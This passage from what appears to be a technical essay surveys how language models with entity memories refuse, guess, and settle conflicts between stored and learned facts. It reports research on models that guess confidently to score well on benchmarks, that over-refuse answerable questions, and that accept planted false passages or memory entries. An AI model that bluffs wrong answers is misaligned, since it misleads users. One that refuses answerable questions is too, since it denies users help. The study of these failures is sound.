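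EaE returns the nearest entity, so it answered "1990s" when its table had no row for 1989. Forcing a model to write a valid name has the same effect. The wrong answer looks like a correct one and would pass a check against the list of names.

The lookup weights don't reveal the problem either, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the earlier example of Darwin, the scores were 2, 1 and 0, but scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give exactly the same weights. A row that hardly fits the question can therefore get as much weight as a perfect match. The raw scores do differ, so a system can ignore entries that score too low, as Co-LMLM does with a similarity threshold.

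When the memory has no entry for the answer, free-form EDMem falls back on its weights. It can still answer many questions correctly this way, since a version retrained with an empty table got about 27.5% of TriviaQA questions right. But that version also answered the other questions, mostly wrongly, and nothing in its output distinguished guesses from answers stored in its weights.

Declining to answer avoids both kinds of false name but loses some correct answers, as ReFactX's results on Mintaka and WebQSP showed. A system can also combine the designs by trying the store, then the weights, and then declining. To do so, it has to detect when the store lacks the answer, and then when the weights do too.

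### Teaching KBLaM to refuse

KBLaM, which gives a chatbot one key and value per stored fact, learns from examples to recognize when its store lacks the answer. For each training example, Wang and colleagues drew between 10 and 100 facts at random from a pool of 120,000, treated them as the whole store, and added a question and a target answer. In 90% of the examples, one or more of the facts answered the question and the rest were distractors. In the other 10%, none of the facts was relevant, and the target answer was always "Sorry, I cannot find relevant information in the KB."

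GPT had written the facts, with instructions to make each value unrelated to the entity's name, so KBLaM couldn't infer the purpose of an invented software tool from its name. If it could have, training would have rewarded it for answering without reading the store.

To test refusal, Wang and colleagues asked 100 questions at a time, of which the store could answer 80, and repeated the test with five random seeds. They measured:

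- **Precision:** the share of KBLaM's refusals that were justified.
- **Recall:** the share of the unanswerable questions that it refused.

As the store grew, KBLaM still recognised missing facts about as well as before (constant recall), but it began to refuse questions that the store could answer (falling precision). The same Llama 3 model, with the facts pasted into its prompt and an instruction to refuse if necessary, showed the same pattern with a steeper decline. Memory limits kept that comparison to 200 facts.

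One possible cause is KBLaM's correction for large stores, which reduces the influence of every fact, including the relevant one, so the model may respond as if that fact were missing. Another is that Wang and colleagues trained KBLaM with small stores because training failed with larger ones.

How much a loss of precision matters depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Suppose KBLaM refuses all 20 unanswerable questions and 5 of the 80 answerable ones. Then 20 of its 25 refusals are correct, a precision of 80%. If it had the same error rates in a service where only 1 question in 100 is unanswerable, then out of 10,000 questions it would correctly refuse 100 and wrongly refuse about 620, a precision of 14%.

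The constant recall doesn't fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that KBLaM doesn't start to hallucinate as the store grows. Recall covers only the unanswerable questions, and KBLaM can also read the wrong fact when the right one is in the store. The unanswerable questions were also unrelated to anything stored. A harder test would use a store that has several facts about Ada Lorne but not her birthplace.

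Refusal training doesn't help with the other weakness Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the loss of exact names and numbers, because the model should decline only when a fact is missing, and here the fact is present. The model could find the entry for Lorne's birthplace and still write "Marwick". Wang and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for descriptions and objectives, which are what they tested. For names and numbers, they suggest varying the compression with the amount of information in a fact. They also think larger and more varied training data would improve the weaker results on Enron's emails.

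### Why a model guesses without such training

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of a language model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They argue that the model would produce false statements even if everything in that text were true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to judge are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The two error rates are then related by:

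err ≥ 2 × err_valid − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here err is how often the model generates an error, err_valid is how often it misclassifies a statement as valid or erroneous, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities.

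Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. Then err_valid is close to 1/2, |V| ÷ |E| is tiny, and the bound on err is close to 1. The model has learned that a date belongs in the sentence, but nearly every date it could write is wrong.

For facts of this arbitrary kind, Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts δ and two corrections:

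err ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

In this version, s is the share of facts seen once, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two corrections total about one percentage point.

The bound applies only to models that imitate text closely. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. A memory that declines to answer whenever it lacks an entry is similar, and it escapes the bound by not answering most of the questions people might ask.

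Later training could teach a chatbot to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at best.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

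p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

OpenAI's SimpleQA results, which Kalai and colleagues use as an example, show how much the scoring rule matters. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, but if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model would score −4.

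External memory doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that this kind of scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive, and the same must be true of a lookup in an entity memory. However, they argue from an analysis of incentives and don't train the same model under both scoring rules to see how much guessing the usual rule causes.

### Internal signals for known and unknown names

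To decline a question for lack of knowledge, a system must first detect that the knowledge is missing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals of missing knowledge in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, none of which has an entity memory. They asked the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

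They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a few components from a large learned list, each a direction in the space of hidden states. One direction was active almost only for known entities, and another almost only for unknown ones. The second was active for "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and for slightly altered titles such as "20 Angry Men".

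To see whether the signals affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of one direction, d, to the hidden state:

new x = x + α d

Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. These were heavy interventions, with added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

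The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by blocking recall. Some attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) normally copy facts about an entity from its name to the position where the model writes the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the direction, those heads attended less to the name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar entities suppress them. Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin, it says it has no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess.

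The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. In a longer paper in the company's online research series, Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Several "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined without this suppression when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

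So a model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about the entity. Entity memories can have the same weakness. A row for Karpathy in EaE's table would match the question very well even if it held no information about his papers, so even a threshold on the raw score wouldn't detect that the information was missing. In principle, KBLaM can handle this better because each of its keys represents a property as well as a name.

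The signals are also incomplete. In the Karpathy paper's companion experiments, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a sign of uncertainty just before a chatbot answers. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the best sign in an earlier Gemma model would pick out the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful but would leave many errors undetected. A model also doesn't always act on what it detects. A forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline.

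### Asking about things that don't exist

Questions about invented entities test refusal directly, because any specific answer must be false. Bang and colleagues created two sets of such entities for the HalluLens benchmark. For the first, they recombined words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked that the results were not in the source databases. This gave 8,000 names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For the second, they had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, then used a search engine to check that none existed.

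Bang and colleagues then asked 13 models for information about each name. A grading model labeled whether each reply treated the thing as real, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and counted how often the models refused. The results for six of the models follow.

| Model | Accepted recombined names | Accepted invented businesses, events and brands | Refused real questions |
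|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

Recombined names fooled every model more often. Like "Ann Leigh" in the earlier example, they are new combinations of familiar parts. A Latin species name also provides clues for a description. One Claude model described the non-existent "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could say with confidence.

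Some of the apparent caution is a general tendency to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it also refused five out of six real questions. A model that refuses often can still accept invented names. Claude 3 Sonnet refused more than half of the real questions, while Qwen2.5 14B refused only 16%, yet Claude 3 Sonnet accepted more invented names.

The field ranks models mainly by accuracy, which may encourage guessing, but developers evidently still have a lot of freedom to train models not to guess. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate on real questions ranged from 1% to 83%.

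### Confident errors in 2026

All of those models date from 2024. For current ones, the best figures come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose with a confidence target of 50%. The hallucination rate is:

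wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

It shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer.

In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis had recorded on its *AA-Omniscience* test was 17%, for Grok 4.20. By the start of November, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11% on version 1.1 of the test. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

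Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but it was not the most cautious model. Its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of all the questions wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 69% (22 ÷ 32). Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once the penalty is a little more than half a point, and at nine points it scores about 18, compared with −130 for Claude Fable 5.1. A low hallucination rate isn't enough, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

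These figures matter for any memory that falls back on the model's weights. If the same rates held for the question about Ada Lorne, with Marrick missing from the store and unknown to the model, Claude Fable 5.1 would name a wrong town about two times in three, and Gemini 4 Carbon about one time in nine.

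## What happens when the memory contradicts what the model has learned

The most direct way to test whether a model follows its memory is to make the memory contradict the weights. Emptying EDMem's table showed only how well a model can learn to work without one. Suppose a model learned in training that the composer Ada Lorne comes from Marrick, and someone changes the fact stored in memory to Dunholt. If the model then answers "Dunholt", the edited fact determined the answer, but if it still answers "Marrick", the answer came from the weights or another entry.

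### A memory of editable facts

In *Facts as Experts* (2020), Verga, Sun and colleagues built a model that makes this test easy to run. They renamed it FILM, for Fact Injected Language Model, in *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (2021). FILM keeps EaE's table of entity vectors and adds a second memory that holds 1.54 million Wikidata facts.

The second memory groups facts by subject and relation. Each pair, such as (Charles Darwin, born in), forms a key, and the value is the set of objects that complete the fact. Darwin's key returns a set with one member, the United Kingdom, while (United Kingdom, has city) returns many. The model computes each key from vectors it already has:

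a = W_a [s ; r]

Here, s is the subject's row in the entity table, r is a learned vector for the relation, and W_a is a learned matrix. Adding a fact about known entities therefore requires no training, although a new entity would still need a trained row.

To answer a question, FILM:

1. adds a mask token to the end of the question and runs the text through all twelve layers;
2. forms a query from the mask's hidden state and finds the key that matches it best;
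3. blends the vectors of the objects in that key's set into one vector, f, giving more weight to objects that fit the question;
4. mixes f with c, the vector it would have used to choose an answer without the fact memory;
5. returns the entity whose vector has the highest dot product with the mixture.

The mixture is:

q = λc + (1 − λ)f

λ is the probability that the lookup gives to a special "null" fact, whose set of objects is empty. In training, the null fact is the correct result whenever no stored fact connects an entity in the text to the hidden answer. FILM therefore relies more on c when the memory is less likely to have a relevant fact.

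FILM always answers with a stored entity, so it can't misspell a name as EDMem can. But c can still outweigh the fact that FILM retrieved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c gives Marrick a score of 10 and Dunholt 2, while f gives Marrick 1 and Dunholt 6. The final scores are:

Marrick: 10λ + 1(1 − λ) = 1 + 9λ

Dunholt: 2λ + 6(1 − λ) = 6 − 4λ

The model returns the old answer, Marrick, whenever λ is above 5/13, or about 0.38. At λ = 0.4, it would return Marrick even though the edited fact gets 60% of the weight.

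### Adding facts and overwriting them

Verga and colleagues first tested whether FILM could use facts absent from its training. For each question, they deleted every training passage that mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, and every stored fact that connected the two. They also removed training questions that shared an answer with a test question. After training, they added the missing facts to the memory and changed nothing else. They used WebQSP and FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions with answers in the Freebase knowledge base.

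| Condition | FreebaseQA | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Facts available throughout | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| Facts removed | 38.7% | 32.3% |
| Facts removed, then added for the test | 48.0% | 39.2% |

Adding the facts recovered about half of the loss on FreebaseQA and four-fifths on WebQSP. Some of the remaining loss may come from the entity vectors, because FILM was never trained on a passage that mentioned the two entities together. EaE, which has no memory where new facts can be added, scored 28.6% on FreebaseQA and 29.4% on WebQSP with the same passages removed.

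These added facts filled gaps, so they didn't contradict anything in the weights. To test a real conflict, Verga and colleagues replaced the answer to every FreebaseQA test question with a plausible alternative, an entity that appeared in the same kind of relation and shared at least three Wikipedia categories with the original. They edited the memory to match and left the training text unchanged. In the 2020 version, the model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. They attributed this to the contradiction between the new facts and the knowledge in the model's parameters.

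The 2021 experiment suggests that part of the problem was other facts in the memory, which led the model away from the new answer. When Verga and colleagues deleted each old fact and inserted the new one, FILM gave the new answer 54.5% of the time. When they also deleted every other fact that involved the question's entity or the old answer, the figure rose to 70.3%. If the memory still records that Lorne went to school in Marrick, for example, changing only her birthplace may not be enough.

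With the stricter deletion, correcting one birthplace would erase everything else the memory holds about Lorne and about Marrick. It also removes competing keys, which makes the lookup easier, so 70.3% is probably optimistic for an ordinary edit. Neither version of the paper reports how many of the failures were the old answer and how many were some third entity, so the results don't show how often the model's learned answer overrode the memory.

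### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) did make that distinction in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, for models that read text instead of stored vectors. They took questions with a passage containing the answer and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model answered "Germany".

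The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o) and the substitute (p_s), and defined the memorisation ratio as:

M_R = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

A ratio of 0 means the model never gave the original answer, and a ratio of 1 means it never gave the substitute. The formula leaves out other answers, which were common. A model that gave the original answer 10 times, the substitute 10 times and something else 80 times would have a ratio of 0.5, the same as a model that gave the original and the substitute 50 times each.

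Their main model was T5, trained on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. The ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. The 1.5% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model relied on the passage, because the model may have had no memorised answer to revert to. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that a low ratio can't distinguish a model that relies on the passage from one that never learned the original answer.

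Several things raised the ratio:

- **Model size.** On familiar questions it rose from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.
- **Poor retrieval in training.** A model trained on passages that often lacked the answer learned to pay them less attention.
- **Implausible substitutes.** When a word or name replaced a date or number, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.
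- **Obscure substitutes.** The model accepted a famous person in place of the original answer more readily than an unknown one, again mainly on familiar questions.

A model that could only copy words from the passage had a ratio near zero, but it copied the wrong words for at least 15% of the questions it had previously got right. Training on altered passages worked better, cutting T5's ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raising its accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%. Reading more passages also helped. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained to read many passages at once.

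### Which source wins in newer models

Chatbots now accept a contradicting statement far more readily than T5 did, at least when nothing in the prompt encourages them to reject it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, grouped by the popularity of the subject. Each question came with a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). In one condition, the false sentence preceded the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

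The table shows the share of false answers each model adopted. In each cell, the first figure is for the least popular third of subjects and the second is for the most popular third.

| Model | Sentence alone | After committing to an answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 12% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 12% / 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% / 3% |
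| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 56% / 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 77% / 39% |

Popularity mattered little for most models when the sentence stood alone, but much more once the model had stated its own answer. The prompt's instruction mattered most. When instructed to rely only on the document, every model adopted the false answer essentially every time.

However, without any document, the models answered only 40% (DeepSeek) to 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, so a false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. Many of these cases were therefore not true conflicts. This probably explains part of the popularity effect, since the models had learned less about obscure films and people.

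Whether a model keeps its memorised answer can depend heavily on how the prompt is written. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with simpler prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to keep the memorised answer more often, as in Longpre and colleagues' results. But changing only the wording of the question could shift the share of memorised answers by at least 80 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Expanding the false statement into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to accept it. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised capital was more likely to be kept for more popular countries, but popularity had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly.

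*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test to an edited fact memory. It gave nine open models true and false triples about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to turn the triples into sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness to the triples averaged 4.49 for true ones and 4.44 for false ones. For the two largest models the gap was only 0.02. There were still clear cases where a model wrote what it had learned in training instead of what the triple said. Given a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year.

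This result is limited evidence about question answering for two reasons. The models only had to restate a fact they were given, while question answering would also require them to find the fact and use it instead of their own answer. They had also learned little about the subjects. Even the best model could distinguish true, false and fictional triples only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so many of the false triples probably contradicted nothing the model had learned.

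Learned knowledge can also interfere without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote Wikipedia passages on famous topics with invented names, dates and numbers, without changing the reasoning each question required. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question, but the wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones. The memorisation ratio would miss most of these errors because it counts only the original answer and the substitute.

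### The competition inside the model

Earlier work, summarised in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), suggests that a transformer stores facts mainly in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and uses the prompt through attention heads that copy from earlier text. This led to the idea of settling conflicts by switching off either the heads that serve learned facts or those that serve the prompt, but the division is unreliable because the source a head favours can depend on the kind of conflict. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), half of the heads that most favoured the prompt when the conflict was a single swapped word favoured learned facts when the conflict was a coherent passage.

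A broader signal seems more stable. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questions alone and the same questions preceded by a false passage. At one layer, they subtracted the average hidden state with the passage from the average without it. They used the resulting direction to steer the models in new conflicts, much as Ferrando and colleagues did with their "known" and "unknown" directions. Adding it to the hidden state pushes the model towards its memorised answer, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the passage. Steering towards memory raised the share of memorised answers from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering Llama towards the passage raised the share of answers taken from it only from 49.4% to 55.5%, so the direction only partly controls the choice. Without any steering,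 increasing the supporting context from one passage to eight raised Llama's use of the false answer from 49.4% to 73.5%.

Fouilhé and colleagues translated the hidden state after each layer into token probabilities, and found that the memorised answer and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. If the same holds for entity memories, the position of the lookup matters. EaE and EDMem read their tables early enough for later layers to override the result. FILM adds its fact after the last layer, so the outcome depends directly on λ and on how strongly c favours the old answer. But all of these experiments supplied the conflicting fact as text, and a vector added to the hidden state might behave differently.

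### When the model should not follow the memory

A model that always followed its memory would pass every overwriting test and would repeat every error in the store. Whether it should follow an entry depends on which source is more likely to be right. Suppose that 2% of stored facts are wrong, and that the model's own answers about obscure people are wrong 30% of the time. If the errors are independent and exactly one source is right, the probability that it is the store is:

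(0.98 × 0.30) ÷ (0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70) ≈ 0.95

For very famous people, the model might be wrong only 1% of the time. The probability then falls to:

(0.98 × 0.01) ÷ (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.33

Given these numbers, a model should accept corrections about obscure people and resist corrections about famous ones. Jeripity Venkata found roughly this pattern.

The calculation fails when a fact has changed since training, because the model can be confident and out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist new information most on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that whether a fact is of this kind predicts resistance better than popularity does. The facts that most need updating may therefore be among the hardest to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect in PopQA,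 but PopQA's questions mostly concern fixed facts such as a film's director.

It also fails when someone plants a false entry, because an attacker can choose a plausible one. Longpre and colleagues' models mostly rejected a name offered in place of a date, but a wrong answer of the right type is much harder to notice. FILM's λ doesn't prevent this, because it measures whether the memory has a relevant fact, not whether the fact is credible. A planted birthplace for Ada Lorne would match the question as well as the real one.

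Telling a model to check its source can make it more likely to accept a false one. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models news-style passages that supported a planted false answer. When the prompt let GPT-5.1 give whichever answer it believed, the model adopted the false answer to 42.7% of questions about events before its training data ended. The figure rose to 74.8% when the prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to use the passage as the main basis for its answer, because a fluent, consistent falsehood passes that kind of check. When the passage was true, the same prompt made the model decline many questions, and its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%.

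A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge worked much better. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had abandoned under the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. A language model both wrote the passages and graded the answers, so the exact figures may be off, but the differences between prompts are large.

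A model that distrusts its context can also misreport it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet accurately reported only 66.7% of documents whose claims conflicted with what it had learned, and only 10.3% when it reasoned step by step first. It often treated the source as a parody or thought experiment, although its task was only to report what the document claimed, whether or not it agreed. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise concludes that always following the context and always trusting what the model has learned can both do harm.

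A warning also helps little when the model doesn't already know the relevant facts. The models could answer at most 10% of Lai and Huang's questions about events after their training data ended unaided. On a subset of these questions, the warning reduced o4-mini's adoption of false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%. An external memory is most useful for such facts, so the main protection against a false entry about them has to be checking it before storing it.

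## Training a model to look facts up instead of memorising them

A memory entry competes with what the model has learned, so another remedy is to keep the model from memorising conflicting answers. If a model never learns that Ada Lorne comes from Marrick, an entry listing Dunholt won't conflict with a learned answer. Ordinary training works against this because it rewards the model for predicting each fact stated in the training text.

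*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes LMLM, a model that queries a database when it needs a fact. The training loss ignores the facts that the database returns, so the model isn't rewarded for memorising them. The final version of the paper, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), changed "large" to "limited" in the model's name.

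### Leaving the fact out of the loss

Before training, a separate model inserts lookups into the text. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" then has five parts:

1. the words "Napoleon was born on";
2. a query, made up of the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "Birth Date";
3. the value that the database returns, "August 15, 1769";
4. a marker that ends the lookup;
5. the date again, as part of the sentence.

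The training loss is:

L = −Σ m_t log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

The mask m_t is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for every other token. LMLM therefore learns to write the query and the sentence but is not trained to predict the value.

The date in part 5 still counts towards the loss, but the same date is already in the context a few tokens back, and copying it is much easier than memorising it. Zhao and colleagues checked this with invented author biographies. A model trained with the ordinary loss soon learned to predict the values, which suggests that it was memorising them, while one trained with the masked loss predicted them poorly throughout training.

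The mask covers only the facts that the annotating model identifies. GPT-4o annotated a small set of documents, and a Llama model trained on those examples annotated the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples. Zhao and colleagues also trained versions that moved only some of these facts to the database, starting with those hardest for an ordinary model to learn. FActScore rose as they moved more facts, with no loss in general language understanding.

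### A query written in words

LMLM writes each lookup query, made up of an entity and a relation, token by token like any other text. A program turns the query into a vector and returns the value of the most similar stored entry if the similarity is at least 0.6. In the biography tests, a lookup with no such match returned the word "unknown", which LMLM had never been trained to handle.

The 382-million-parameter version answered 50.8% of PopQA's questions about rare entities, compared with 22.7% for a model trained on the same text without lookups. Its FActScore was 31.9%, against 14.0%.

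Zhao and colleagues also tried a prefix tree, which allowed only queries that matched a stored entity and relation, but the FActScore fell from 31.9% to 23.5%. They suggest that the tree left the model too few options because the database was too small. As with GCR's paths, a query could be valid without being useful.

The tree controls only the query, and nothing controls what LMLM writes after a lookup. These three lookups come from a biography it wrote of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura:

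| Relation in the query | Value returned | What LMLM then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Birth Date | January 27, 1997 | 27th January 1997 |
| Joined Club Year | Kawasaki Frontale | 2013 |
| Competition Debut | Uruguay | 2019 Copa América |

In the first row, LMLM restated the value in another format. In the second, the sentence needed a year but the database returned a football club, so LMLM generated a year itself. This bypass is hard to detect because a log would show a successful lookup immediately before the unsupported date.

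### A query taken from the hidden state

Triples can't express every fact, and a badly worded query can miss an entry that exists. Co-LMLM, from the same research group at Cornell, avoids both problems. Each entry in its store has a vector as its key and a short text as its value, such as a name, a date or a phrase. To look something up, the model writes a special token called the fact marker, and its last hidden state at that token becomes the query.

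In the training text, each fact comes with a question that it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents in this way, and Feldman and colleagues then trained two small models to annotate the rest. The loss has two terms:

L = L_text + λ L_match, with λ = 0.25

L_text = −Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁), summing over tokens outside the returned facts

L_text works like LMLM's masked loss. It includes the opening fact marker, because the model has to learn when to look something up. L_match teaches it what to look for. In a batch of B facts, let f_i be the hidden state at the marker for fact i, and q_i the hidden state at the end of the matching question, both scaled to length 1. Then:

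L_match = −(1 ÷ 2B) Σ [log a_i + log b_i]

a_i = exp(f_i · q_i ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(f_i · q_k ÷ τ)

b_i = exp(q_i · f_i ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(q_i · f_k ÷ τ)

The sums over k run over the whole batch. The value a_i is the probability of picking the right question for a given fact, and b_i is the probability of picking the right fact for a given question. The constant τ is set to 0.07 and magnifies small differences in similarity. In a batch of two questions, if a fact has a similarity of 0.6 to its own question and 0.5 to the other, a_i is about 0.81. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9, a_i rises to more than 0.99, which leaves little to gain.

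After training, Feldman and colleagues ran the model over its training text again. At each fact marker, they stored the hidden state as a key and the original words as its value. Two passages that state the same fact should get similar keys, since training pulled both towards similar questions. Wikipedia yielded about 240 million entries.

In one published example of a complete lookup, the question is "Who is the author of Smoke?" and the expected answer is the novelist Lisa Unger.

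1. Co-LMLM writes a fact marker straight after the question, before any other word.
2. A program compares the hidden state at the marker with the stored keys and finds the closest one.
3. The similarity passes the threshold of 0.7, so the program inserts the value, "Lisa Unger", and a closing marker.
4. Co-LMLM continues from there and writes "Lisa Unger" itself.
5. Before scoring, the evaluators delete the inserted text, so only the model's own copy of the name counts.

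To test whether the hidden state makes a better query than words, Feldman and colleagues trained a version that writes out a question before each fact. It answered 7.5% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 21.7% for the equivalent Co-LMLM. Forming each query also took 13 times as long, mostly because the model had to write about 13 extra tokens.

### How much the store adds

The fairest comparison is between models with the same architecture and training text. All the models in the table have about 360 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the stores. The LMLM in the table is an improved version that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison.

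| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA (rare entities) | SimpleQA Verified | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 7.5% | 16.2% | 0.3% | 10.0% |
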